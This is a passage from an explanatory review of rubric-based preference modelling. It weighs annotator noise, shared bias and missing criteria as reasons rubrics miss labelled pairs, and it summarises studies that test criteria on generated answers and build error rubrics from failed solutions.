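If two annotators agree on 80% of pairs, and each independently makes the correct choice with the same probability, that probability is about 89%. A perfect rubric would therefore match one annotator's choices only about 89% of the time. If the actual rubric matched 75%, annotator noise would account for about 11 points of the 25-point shortfall, and something else would account for the other 14.

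Annotators may also share a bias, such as preferring long answers, that they would reject if someone pointed it out. A good rubric should not reproduce that bias. In other cases, the method didn't find a criterion that people could have stated, or the rubric contains the right criterion but the judge can't apply it.

Three tests on the missed pairs would help distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could ask the annotators to judge the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They could train a model directly on other pairs from the same annotators and check whether it predicts the missed ones. They could then identify the pattern this model learned and ask the annotators whether they endorse it.

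| Explanation | Do annotators repeat their choices? | Does a directly trained model predict them? | Do annotators endorse the pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | About half the time | No better than chance | There is no pattern to endorse |
| Shared bias | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tacit knowledge | Yes | Yes, with enough data | Yes, but they can't turn it into a usable criterion |
| Missing criterion | Yes | Yes | Yes, and they can write it down |
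| Judge can't apply the criterion | Yes | Perhaps | Yes, and it is already in the rubric |

The hardest thing to determine from labels is whether a pattern is a bias or a reasonable preference. For example, lawyers preferred longer legal answers, and it is still unclear whether they were biased toward length or reasonably valued thoroughness. The same difficulty applies to annotator policy models, which recover the pattern in a person's labels.

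None of these studies reports all three tests. Sun and colleagues come closest by examining where SVR and the experts' rubrics succeeded and failed on the 1,147 pairs in RubricBench.

| | Experts' rubrics right | Experts' rubrics wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SVR right | 798 | 152 |
| SVR wrong | 155 | 42 |

Missing criteria, rather than tacit knowledge, seem to explain many of the 155 pairs that only the experts' rubrics got right. When one user asked for a polished version of a personal statement, SVR ranked a neat list of suggestions above the rewritten text, but the experts' rubric required the text itself. When another user pasted 29 numbers without explanation, SVR ranked a confident calculation above a question about what the numbers meant. The experts had written down the criterion that SVR missed here too.

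Sun and colleagues sorted the 42 pairs that both rubrics got wrong into 18 matters of taste, 19 cases where the judge couldn't apply the criteria and 5 probable labelling errors. They inspected the pairs but didn't have anyone judge them again, so the "taste" group could include noise, bias and tacit knowledge.

Noise could also affect many more than five pairs. If a label is arbitrary, each rubric has an even chance of matching it, so two unrelated rubrics would both miss it a quarter of the time. The 42 shared misses are therefore compatible with as many as 168 arbitrary labels, and the other 126 would count as successes for at least one rubric.

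### Testing a criterion before accepting it

Some bad criteria could be caught before they enter a rubric. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, test proposed rubrics on generated answers, starting from a single request and without any recorded preferences. They run two checks:

- To compare two rubrics, the system generates answers that satisfy each one and compares the answers. This is a cheap substitute for training a separate chatbot on each rubric.
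- To find out whether a criterion is necessary, the system generates good answers that violate it, edits them so that they satisfy it, and compares the two versions.

The system favours a rubric that improves the answers in both checks and uses the results to revise it further.

Suppose a rubric for Dana's request includes the criterion "uses headings". The system would write several good answers without headings, then add headings to them. If the new versions are no better, the criterion makes grading more work and may reduce the weight given to telling her to save the messages. A system that learned only from preference pairs could still adopt this criterion if the preferred answers happened to have headings, because those pairs don't show what happens when only the headings change.

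Yang and colleagues report that the method improves both the rubrics and the performance of models that use them. However, the checks still depend on the judge that compares the generated answers. A judge model biased toward headings would approve a criterion that rewards them, so the method can remove criteria that result from accidents of a dataset, but not those that match the judge's bias.

### Keeping the example beside the criterion

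Builders can also reduce the loss by keeping the original cases. In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, Sanders, Weir and colleagues (2026) extract descriptions of errors from a model's failed attempts at coding, mathematics and chemical engineering problems. Each subject's rubric has about 250 items, each with a keyword, a description of fewer than 25 words and advice on recognising the error.

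To check a new solution, a language model first picks the relevant keywords, then compares the solution with the items listed under them. It also reads the failed attempt behind each item, where it may find details that the item's short description leaves out.

The rubrics raised accuracy at classifying solutions by up to 11.6%, mainly because the model caught more of the wrong ones. Sanders and colleagues compared the rubrics with a prompt that had neither descriptions nor failed attempts, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from each.
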